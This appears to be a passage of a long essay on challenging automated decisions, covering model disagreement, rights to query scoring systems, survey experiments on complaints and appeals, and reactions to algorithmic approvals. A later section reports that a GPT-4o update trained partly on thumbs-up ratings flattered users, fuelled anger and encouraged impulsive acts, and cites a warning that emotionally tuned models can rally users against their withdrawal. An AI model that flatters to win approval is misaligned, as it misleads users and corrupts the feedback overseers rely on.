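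Disagreement among the models is limited as an argument for reversal, because the minority's share cannot exceed half. Disagreement alone therefore never shows that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. The 35% is the risk of picking one model at random, before anyone knows which answer it will give, not the probability that Tomas's own refusal was wrong. It does show that his result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to look at his case. The proof also assumes that the data are correct. If all 100 models used the false debt, they could agree to refuse him and all be wrong.

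A decision-maker could still give people the benefit of the doubt when models disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proposes this for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build a set of similarly accurate models, and measured how often the models agreed about the same inmate. The models agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case, so evidence that models disagree may help fewer people than the theory suggests. Where the models do disagree, Singh and Castillo would give the inmate the lowest risk level that any of them assigned. A bank that did the same would approve every applicant whom any of its models approved, and would probably have to accept more defaults.

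It is less clear how much model disagreement matters when a human makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models affect what people decide. Disagreement can also undermine recourse. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) warns that advice calculated for one model may fail under another equally accurate one. Tomas could earn the extra 4,000 and still be turned down if the bank switched models in the meantime.

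Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model did not use and that would change the decision if it did. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and the essay's version history. In another example, from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The general pattern does not apply to him, but he needs some medical knowledge to realise this.

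Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker predicts as well as the evidence allows. The result holds on average and assumes that the extra facts are available for everyone. But people choose what to submit and will mostly leave out facts that hurt their case, so a reviewer who takes each submission at face value will approve too many requests. Whether overruling evidence justifies reversal therefore depends on how strong it is. A detailed version history could clear the student, but a letter promising Tomas a better-paid job might not be enough to get him a loan.

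### Stewart's five failures

Even conclusive evidence achieves nothing if nobody has to act on it. The five failures that Stewart lists each need a different remedy, and Tomas could run into any of them:

| Failure | What happens to Tomas | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opacity | The bank refuses him without a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The bank blames his income, and he cannot check the data or test the claim | Access to the data and a way to test the system |
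| Evidence without forum | He can prove that the debt is another man's, but has nowhere to appeal | A compulsory appeal route |
| Forum without standards | A reviewer hears him, but no rule says what proof is enough | Published criteria and past rulings |
| Standards without remedy | He wins, but the debt stays on his file | A duty to correct the record and the decision |

Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on opacity. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* distinguishes opacity caused by a model's complexity from opacity caused by a company's secrecy. A counterfactual explanation avoids both problems, but it gives Tomas no evidence, because the bank chose what to tell him and he cannot test it.

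### A right to query the system

Stewart, who also studied 168 legal cases, proposes letting people test the system themselves by submitting altered versions of their own application and seeing how the result changes. Wachter and colleagues mention a similar earlier proposal, made in 2014 by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have "what-if" access, mainly so they can find out whether correcting an entry would change the decision.

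Tomas may need only one query to show that the bank's record is wrong, even if he doesn't suspect an error in the debt figure. He enters his true income and debt, and the system returns a passing score of 11. Since the bank refused him, its record must differ from what he entered. This works only if he tests the same version of the model that the bank used, so Stewart would require organisations to keep that version and would presume in the person's favour if they had not.

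Under Stewart's proposal, people would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access, and could then make up to 50 queries. The system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but would not reveal its code or training data. Any of these results would be grounds for an appeal:

- A change that should be irrelevant turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
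- Such a change moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- The person is within 10 percentile points of the cut-off, and the change moves them by more than 5.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart says the numbers can be adjusted. The 15-point limit is meant to exceed random variation, which Stewart estimates at 2 to 5 points from informal testing.

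In Stewart's worked example, Maria, aged 58, applies for a senior engineering job and scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Rewording "25 years enterprise" as "extensive full-stack" raises it to 0.64. She can appeal on either result. The employer could plausibly defend the effect of the rewording, because the two phrases describe different kinds of experience, but would find the effect of the graduation year harder to justify. Stewart leaves such disputes to an independent adjudicator, so a suspicious test result does not reverse the decision by itself.

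Many people would not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who does not know which change in habits matters until the doctor asks about it. Behm might not have connected his illness with the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose their queries. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services and standard sets of tests that run on request, but accepts that many people would still need professional help.

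### Gaming, secrecy and cost

One objection is that people could use queries to learn how to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers or employees. Stewart replies that 50 queries are enough to show whether a system reacts to a particular factor, but far too few to map a system with 10 to 50 factors.

That answer is reasonable for complicated models, but not for simple ones. If a system adds up weighted factors and returns exact scores, someone can work out the formula with one more query than there are factors. Tomas would need three queries. A formula with 43 numerical factors, as many factors as RisCanvi uses, would take 44. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would make this much harder and would still have shown Tomas that something was wrong, but it would rule out the tests that depend on changes in rank.

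Knowing the formula is not always enough to cheat. A bank can check income against payslips, but a hiring system that reacts to the wording of a CV is easier to manipulate. Stewart also points to fair housing testing in the United States. Since 1968, testers there have submitted paired applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race, without the gaming that critics might have predicted. But a landlord's yes or no reveals much less than a series of exact scores. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would give access only to intermediaries such as licensed representatives. Organisations could also cheat by running a fairer version of the system for test queries than for real applications, so Stewart proposes unannounced audits.

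Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Wachter and colleagues argued that a single counterfactual reveals little about a model, but Huang and Grote warn that the answers to many queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They therefore accept a limit on queries, although it reduces people's chances of finding the evidence they need. Showing Tomas the debt on his file reveals much less than answering many queries would.

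Critics of a right to explanation also see a double standard, because institutions do not have to open human decisions to this much scrutiny. Stewart answers that a lawyer can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not software, and that software can be tested far more precisely. The point about cross-examination is strongest in court, since Nadia could not cross-examine a caseworker in an ordinary internal appeal either.

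The cost depends on what organisations have to provide. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, and that handling them costs $5 to $10 each, or $40 million to $80 million a year. If people used testing rights about as often, Stewart expects the infrastructure to add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system. That estimate does not cover training extra models to measure disagreement, and case workers could cost much more. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if an organisation cannot support a proper challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision. Their argument is more persuasive for a mortgage or a welfare benefit than for a €10 phone contract. In all three cases, an organisation could at least send each person it refuses the figures it used. That would have shown Tomas the false debt, and Nadia the monthly income the benefit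 office had wrongly recorded.

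## Experiments on whether people complain and what review they want

Seeing the figures behind a decision helps only people who go on to object. Whether people object may depend on who or what refused them and on the kind of review available. These effects are hard to separate in real life, because people refused by software often differ from people refused by officials. In an experiment, a researcher can show thousands of people the same refusal, randomly vary one detail and compare the answers.

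### The same refusal from a person or an algorithm

Some legal scholars have worried that people will give up more easily against an algorithm, because a challenge may look hopeless if nobody can tell how the program reached its result or who is responsible for it. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*. They surveyed 5,000 people, using quotas to match the US population.

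Every respondent read two short cases. In the first, a well-qualified job seeker submits a CV, completes a video interview and does not get the job. In the second, an unemployed person who is entitled to benefits applies for them, and the state agency flags the application as possible fraud and refuses it. Respondents were told at random, separately for each case, that either an AI algorithm or human staff had made the assessment.

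In the hiring case, 65.3% of those who read about an algorithm called the process unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about human resources staff. In the benefits case, the figures were 70% for an algorithm and 41.5% for officials. The benefits result is more surprising because the refusal was plainly wrong, yet most people who thought officials had made the decision did not call the process unfair. Treyger and colleagues suggest that people excuse an occasional human mistake but take an algorithm's mistake as evidence of a bad process.

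They also asked what respondents would do if the same thing happened to them. These are the answers of those who had called the process unfair:

| Likely response | Job, algorithm | Job, human | Benefits, algorithm | Benefits, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Join a class action | 48.0% | 41.7% | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| Sue | 24.6% | 27.5% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
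| Do nothing | 56.5% | 56.7% | 23.8% | 32.6% |

In the benefits case, people were somewhat more willing to complain about the algorithm, and in both cases they were more willing to join a class action against it. The 2.5-point difference in complaints about the hiring decision could be due to chance. These results give no sign that algorithms discourage people from challenging decisions.

The stakes mattered far more than who made the decision. More than 80% of those who would let the job rejection go said the harm was not serious enough, compared with about one in ten of those who would let the benefit refusal go. Few people answered this follow-up question, and Treyger and colleagues did not rely on it, but a gap of more than 70 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Respondents in the algorithm groups were no more likely than the others to say they couldn't tell whom to blame.

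### Counting everyone who read the case

The 87.2% and 79.8% cover only respondents who called the process unfair, so the difference between them does not measure the algorithm's effect. Random assignment made the full groups roughly comparable. Of the 2,633 people who read the algorithm version of the benefits case, 1,842 called the process unfair, compared with 983 of the 2,367 who read the human version. Those 983 objected even to human officials, so they may be people who object readily to anything. The 1,842 probably include many who would have accepted the same refusal from a person. If so, the 7-point difference understates the algorithm's effect, though other differences between the two groups could inflate it.

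A better comparison keeps everyone in. Suppose that nobody who saw the process as fair would complain. The share of each full group who would complain is then the share who saw unfairness multiplied by the share of those who would act on it:

Algorithm: 0.700 × 0.872 = 0.61

H: 0.415 × 0.798 = 0.33

The gap is now 28 points instead of 7. More than four-fifths of it arises because the algorithm led more people to see the process as unfair, and the rest because those people were slightly more willing to act. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms for disputes, the algorithm affected naming much more than claiming. The same calculation for the hiring case gives about 32% and 11%.

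The assumption behind these figures is too strict for the benefits case, because someone can consider a fraud check reasonable and still appeal to get money the agency owes them. If half of the people who saw no unfairness would also appeal, the figures become 76% and 62%. The gap would disappear only if about 98% of them appealed. So the algorithm very probably made people more willing to complain, but the size of the effect depends on the intentions of people whose answers are missing from the comparison.

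Two features of the survey could have inflated the gap in perceived unfairness. First, everyone read the hiring case before the benefits case, and people who had just read about one algorithm judged the next more harshly, with 74.4% calling it unfair, compared with 65.4% of those whose first case involved human staff. Among people whose first case involved human staff, the gap between algorithm and human in the benefits case was still 25 points. Second, more women than men happened to get the algorithm version of the benefits case, and women were more likely to call either version unfair. But the gap was almost the same for both sexes, at 27 points for women and 28 for men.

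The difference was smaller among Hispanic and non-White respondents (25 points) than among non-Hispanic White respondents (31 points). Treyger and colleagues do not settle on a reason. People who have experienced discrimination from officials may see less to lose when software replaces them, but the survey did not test this.

### What a written case leaves out

These percentages describe what people said they would probably do, and are better read as inclinations than as plans. Nobody in the survey had lost money or had to fill in a complaint form. Respondents also rated each course of action separately. In the algorithm version of the benefits case, 87.2% of those who saw unfairness expected to complain and 23.8% expected to do nothing. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% gave both answers.

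A written case also skips several of the steps at which real people drop out. Nadia, the housing benefit claimant, had to work out that software was involved and that it had made a mistake, while RAND's respondents read both facts in the case description. As an attention check, they also had to identify who had made the decision. The researchers replaced people who failed such checks, so the sample tended to exclude people who don't notice these details, though real claimants include them.

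The survey therefore comes closest to measuring how people react once they know that software has wrongly refused them. It cannot predict an appeal rate, which requires records of real appeals. An online panel may also miss people who struggle with online forms, some of whom will find an automated benefits system especially hard to challenge.

The difference between the two versions is more reliable than the level of complaint in either one. If people overstate their readiness to complain by a similar amount whoever made the decision, comparing the versions will still show the algorithm's effect. But they may overstate it more for an algorithm if indignation at a computer is easier to express in a survey than to act on. Both cases ended badly for the applicant, so the results don't show how people react when an algorithm decides in their favour.

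### Discrimination, outrage and blame

RAND's cases did not mention discrimination. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies showing that people can react more mildly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. The researchers based their material on a recruitment tool, developed and later scrapped by Amazon, that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Some participants read that an algorithm had discriminated against women in this way, and others read that a human resources specialist had.

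Participants were less outraged by the algorithm and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The studies used online samples in the United States, a broadly representative sample in the United Kingdom and employees of Norwegian technology firms. Among the Norwegian employees, greater knowledge of AI did not remove the effect.

Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did. There were reasons to expect the opposite, since an algorithm can reject far more women than one recruiter can, and people tend to judge unusual behaviour more severely. But outrage also depends on motive. Hiring involves many considerations, so an observer who sees a man chosen over a woman has to guess whether prejudice played a part, and participants were less willing to attribute prejudice to a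 program. They were angrier when they read that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had built the program, because they could then suspect the programmers' motives.

This fits RAND's results better than it first appears to. In the benefits case, respondents were more likely to think the algorithm would make too many mistakes (72.4%, against 56.1% for officials) and lacked transparency (60.2% against 45.8%). They were about equally likely to suspect bias (47.1% against 44.1%). Among those who called the hiring process unfair, more suspected bias when humans had decided (73%) than when an algorithm had (63.4%). People seem to expect software to make mistakes and other people to be prejudiced. If so, someone like Nadia, who has a wrong figure to correct, could be readier to object when an algorithm made the decision, while a woman whose CV was marked down could be less angry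 at an algorithm than at a recruiter.

That account depends on people seeing little prejudice in algorithms, and the evidence for this is mixed. In a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is unlikely to come from rival camps of researchers. Many people may have no settled idea of what motive, if any, lies behind a program's output. If so, small differences in the story could change their answers.

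The finding that people blame organisations less when an algorithm discriminates also does not hold everywhere. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. The results may differ because Bigman and colleagues asked about companies hiring staff, whereas citizens may expect a public authority to answer for whatever is done in its name.

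The Dutch respondents assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed its algorithm in-house than to one that had obtained it from outside. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. If Nadia's benefit office had bought its software from a contractor, claimants might blame the office less, even though the office had refused them and could correct the mistake.

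Bigman and colleagues also worry that milder outrage will weaken collective action against discrimination. Answers about class actions in the RAND survey suggest the opposite, but those respondents were reacting to a rejection and a mistaken refusal, neither of which was described as discriminatory. Neither research team observed anyone joining a case.

### Judging people with AI in mind

People may judge human officials differently when software could replace them. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the decision, and if human recruiters did. The researchers varied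 only the order of the two questions.

Respondents were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters if they had considered AI first, and less worried about AI if they had considered human recruiters first. They evidently used whichever they considered first as a standard for judging the other.

RAND's data contain a similar pattern. At the end of the survey, Treyger and colleagues asked whether humans or algorithms generally make less biased decisions. Algorithms were chosen by 62.8% of respondents who had read one case decided by a human and one by an algorithm, compared with 55.5% of those who had read only about humans and 53.4% of those who had read only about algorithms. On accuracy, however, reading about algorithms made people more favourable to humans. Every algorithmic decision RAND's respondents read about was a rejection or a refusal, while the Exeter researchers only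 asked people to imagine being assessed.

The Exeter experiment measured worry about discrimination, not complaints, but it suggests that the spread of automated decisions could lead people to question decisions made entirely by humans. It also makes surveys on this subject harder to compare, because people's answers about algorithms depend partly on what they were thinking about just beforehand.

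### Choosing between hiring systems

Researchers can use a conjoint experiment to measure how much people value a right of appeal. Asking people directly whether they would like one is not very informative, because almost anyone would say yes if they had to give up nothing for it. In the experiment, respondents see two options side by side, each described by the same list of features, and pick one. The researcher varies the details of each feature at random and repeats the exercise many times to work out how much each feature affects the choice.

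Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose one hiring system from each of eight pairs. The systems differed in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether an independent body checked them for bias. They also differed in whether applicants got an explanation, whether they could ask for a human evaluation from the start, and whether they could have a human review a rejection.

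About half the systems offered an appeal, meaning the second look by a human. One system in each pair had to win, so the average system won 50% of the time. Systems with an appeal won about 58% of the time and those without about 42%, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. Because chance had distributed the other features evenly, the appeal itself must account for the difference. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of every feature in this way:

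| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
| --- | --- |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
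| An independent bias audit | +6.8 |

In one of the pairs, System A's AI decided alone, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B, a human decided with suggestions from AI and applicants got an explanation, but 30% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected. The two were otherwise identical. System B gains 28.7 points for the human and 12.8 for the explanation, 41.5 in all, while System A gains 28.5 for its accuracy. On these averages, B is more attractive even though it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified people.

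Job seekers valued an appeal more than twice as highly as a bias audit, yet New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on an audit. The law also requires a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but employers do not have to provide that process. An audit may protect many applicants at once, but it gives a rejected individual no way to challenge the decision.

### Whether an appeal is only for correcting mistakes

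Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people value an appeal. If people value it only for correcting mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. An appeal that corrected every wrongful rejection would help 10 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 30 at the highest.

Its value hardly changed. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval fell within that limit. The interval for the appeal fell within 3 points, as did the interval for the option of a human evaluation from the start. The interval for the bias audit fell within 5 points.

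Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value procedures partly for their own sake, for example because being able to object is a sign of respect. Their experiment gives some support to a similar theoretical claim in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, but they point out other possible explanations. Applicants may trust an appeal less when the system makes many mistakes, or may assume that a system with an appeal is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Either could cancel out the extra value of correcting more errors.

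Rushed answers could also produce a flat result. Judging by the payment and the hourly rate, respondents spent about five minutes on the whole survey. Some may have counted the attractive features in each column without considering how an appeal and an error rate interact. However, 92% correctly reported afterwards that the error rate had varied, so they had at least read it.

The appeal on offer was also unusually good, because it was free and the description didn't say how long it would take or how likely it was to succeed. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Lyons and others found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. A job seeker who expected to wait two months for an answer might give up the appeal in exchange for a lower error rate.

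Respondents also could not reject both systems, though some might have wanted to. Many people put up with procedures they dislike. On a five-point scale, Wang's respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer therefore cannot conclude from a large number of applications that applicants accept its software.

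### Permits and the limits of human discretion

Unlike job seekers, people dealing with a public authority usually cannot apply elsewhere. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used a conjoint experiment to ask people in the UK which system should process applications for immigration visas and local parking permits. Every system combined software with human administrators in varying proportions.

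An appeals system made people more willing to accept the software and more likely to consider the procedure fair. Higher accuracy, greater transparency, lower cost and keeping private companies out of the process also did both. Greater human involvement generally increased acceptance too, but had less influence on perceived fairness. It also did little to make up for other faults, such as inaccuracy. This resembles the finding that job seekers did not value an appeal more when errors were common.

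Horvath and colleagues found one exception to the preference for humans. They described parking permits in two ways, with administrators having either little discretion or a lot, and respondents preferred less human input when administrators had a lot. People may want a human to consider a visa applicant's circumstances but expect the council to apply the same parking rules to everyone. They may also suspect that officials with a lot of discretion will do favours.

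The respondents in this experiment chose a system for the public to use. Someone whose own parking permit has just been refused might welcome an official with discretion.

### A human who decides and a human who supervises

In a Delft study of fairness perceptions, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used the example of a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers, to find out what mattered to them about the decision-maker. Three things stood out: whether a human took part, what type of model the software used, and where its data came from.

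They then varied all three in an online experiment with 223 participants. The municipality used software either alone or together with a human, the model either followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and the data were either public or non-public. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (whether it meant well by them) and integrity (whether it kept to sound principles), as well as the fairness of the whole process.

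Only the presence of a human had a clear effect on these ratings. Participants rated a human with software as more able and more benevolent than software alone, and an unplanned analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also rated the process as fairer. Benevolence did not have the same link with fairness, so a competent and principled official may do more than a sympathetic one to convince a sceptical landlord that the process is fair.

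This last step is less certain than the first. Whether participants read about a human was random, but how much integrity they then saw in the municipality was not. Some might have rated its integrity highly because they already thought the process was fair. Participants who agreed with the rental policy also saw more integrity in the decision-maker and more fairness in the process, so their opinions of the policy seemed to affect their answers. A landlord who complains about the software may object to the rule it enforces, and a better reviewer would not settle that complaint.

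Earlier research on adding a human had mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues cite two experiments, one of them their own, in which a human supervisor did not significantly affect perceived fairness. The human supervised every decision in one experiment and only the software's low-confidence decisions in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own result was so much stronger partly because their job seekers read that a human would decide, while participants in the earlier lending experiment read only that a human would supervise. This resembles the legal distinction between a reviewer with real authority and one who only glances at the score.

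How an experiment presents options may also affect the results. Yurrita and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagtegaal that compared decisions made by a human alone with decisions made by a human and an algorithm. For complex tasks, people preferred the combination when they saw both options side by side, but this preference disappeared when separate groups each judged one option. Conjoint experiments show options side by side, so they may exaggerate the importance of differences that a real applicant, who deals with only one system, would hardly notice.

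The human decision-makers people prefer may also decide poorly. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were meant to check, and other research in which their interventions made the results less accurate. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' own study slightly preferred, by 3 points, a human who received AI suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had let through. Only the human who received suggestions could notice that the AI had wrongly rejected someone, yet the preference was no stronger when the AI wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%.

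## Praise for AI systems and what companies do with it

Unlike the RAND research, *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) tested how people react to good news as well as bad when it comes from an algorithm or a human. Across ten studies, people reacted less positively to a favourable decision if an algorithm had made it, but the difference was smaller for refusals. Managers had predicted otherwise. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that companies often hesitate to use algorithms because they worry about how customers will react when things go wrong.

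### Taking credit for an acceptance

Yalcin and colleagues explain the result by saying that people like to take credit for good outcomes and find this easier when a human has judged them. If a loan officer approves Tomas, he can tell himself that she recognised a reliable borrower. If a program approves him, he may feel that he was just a number that came out high enough. If he is refused, he can protect his self-respect by blaming a careless officer as easily as a crude program. Participants did not treat an algorithm's approval as better proof of merit, although Puntoni pointed out that people could reason that way if they expect algorithms to be more objective.

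Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, describes the basic design of the studies. Participants applied for something like a loan or a membership, were randomly told that an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected them, and then rated the company. In one study, they applied to a country club that accepted everybody. The reviewer was a real person called Sam, a plain algorithm, or an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam. Participants rated the club higher when the real Sam had accepted them than when the plain algorithm had. They rated it about as highly when the algorithm with the cartoon face had accepted them as when the real Sam had.

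In another study, telling people that an employee monitored the algorithm did not raise ratings to the level given when a human decided. In a third, the company did not mention who had decided, and people assumed it was a human. A company can therefore get some of the higher ratings people give to human decisions by not saying who decided, or by adding a face to its software. Neither improves the decision, so high ratings are poor evidence that a system decides well.

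The two schools' accounts give the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether a company would notice the lost warmth. Independent replications are hard to find. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, notes that earlier research on people's aversion to algorithms mostly concerned forecasts and recommendations rather than decisions. The small difference for refusals also seems at odds with RAND's finding that people judged an algorithm's refusal more harshly, though RAND asked about the fairness of the process and Yalcin and colleagues asked about the company.

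Participants rated companies but did not write to them. If warmth leads people to send thanks, a bank that replaced its loan officers with software might get fewer thank-you letters for the same approvals.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the over-agreeable GPT-4o

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can praise a reply by clicking a thumbs-up button. ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented case of praise changing an AI system, although a chatbot's reply is not a decision about a person in the way a loan refusal is.

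OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings can become part of a model's training. The company starts with a model trained on large amounts of data and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. It then gives the model prompts, scores the replies, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

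Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. One reply sets out the risks, and the other calls the plan inspired. The figures below are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own figures.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Score if thumbs count for 10% | Score if thumbs count for 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets out the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
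| Calls the plan inspired | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest reply at 10% and the flattering one at 40%, although the replies and the users' ratings are the same in both cases.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, may have contributed, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

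Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, saw by that Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it the next day.

The trial with users was badly suited to catching this fault because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval, approval isn't an independent check on that training. OpenAI now says it will block a release over a behavioural problem even when such trials look good.

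People can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant, but may need months to find out whether its advice was good. In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help catch bad advice, at least if users come back to rate it again once they know how it turned out. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up ratings at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both could be right, because a thumbs-down may be more informative than a thumbs-up.

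### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many objected under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user had lost a creative partner in a small business, and another wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. But only 31 posts used such words, and all 1,482 came from 381 accounts.

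Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected far more posts, 61,846 from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% called for access to GPT-4o, and about 1% called for compensation or a similar remedy. Like complainants for whom a prompt refund is not enough, these users wanted an answer more often than compensation. The percentages are provisional because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, and has not yet checked how it sorted the demands. Wu has checked only how it sorted users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

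The campaign delayed GPT-4o's retirement and led to some changes in later models. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a better personality and let people adjust features such as warmth. The company also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

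That figure probably understates how many people preferred the old model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, so most people could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in spring 2025 would be 500,000 people, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's data. Neither the hashtag nor the usage figure shows what the typical user wanted.

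People also disagree about how much this praise should count. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety concern in itself. A company could reasonably discount praise that its own product had encouraged in this way. The argument is weaker for people who had built their work around GPT-4o, because they lost a practical tool, whatever they felt about it.

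Days before GPT-4o's February retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of the model. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The campaign to save the model was still going in October, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model without its training data or methods. In November, a similar dispute began over an older way of talking to ChatGPT, which OpenAI plans to retire on 11 December. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep it.

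### Letters of support that companies ask for

Companies also direct praise at officials. On 22 November 2025, Tesla announced on X that the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, had committed to approving its FSD Supervised driver assistance system in February 2026. It urged followers to contact the authority to "express your excitement & thank them", Carscoops reported. The RDW replied that Tesla was expected to show in February that the system met the standards. It thanked those who had already written and asked everyone else not to, because the messages took up customer-service time and would not affect the schedule.

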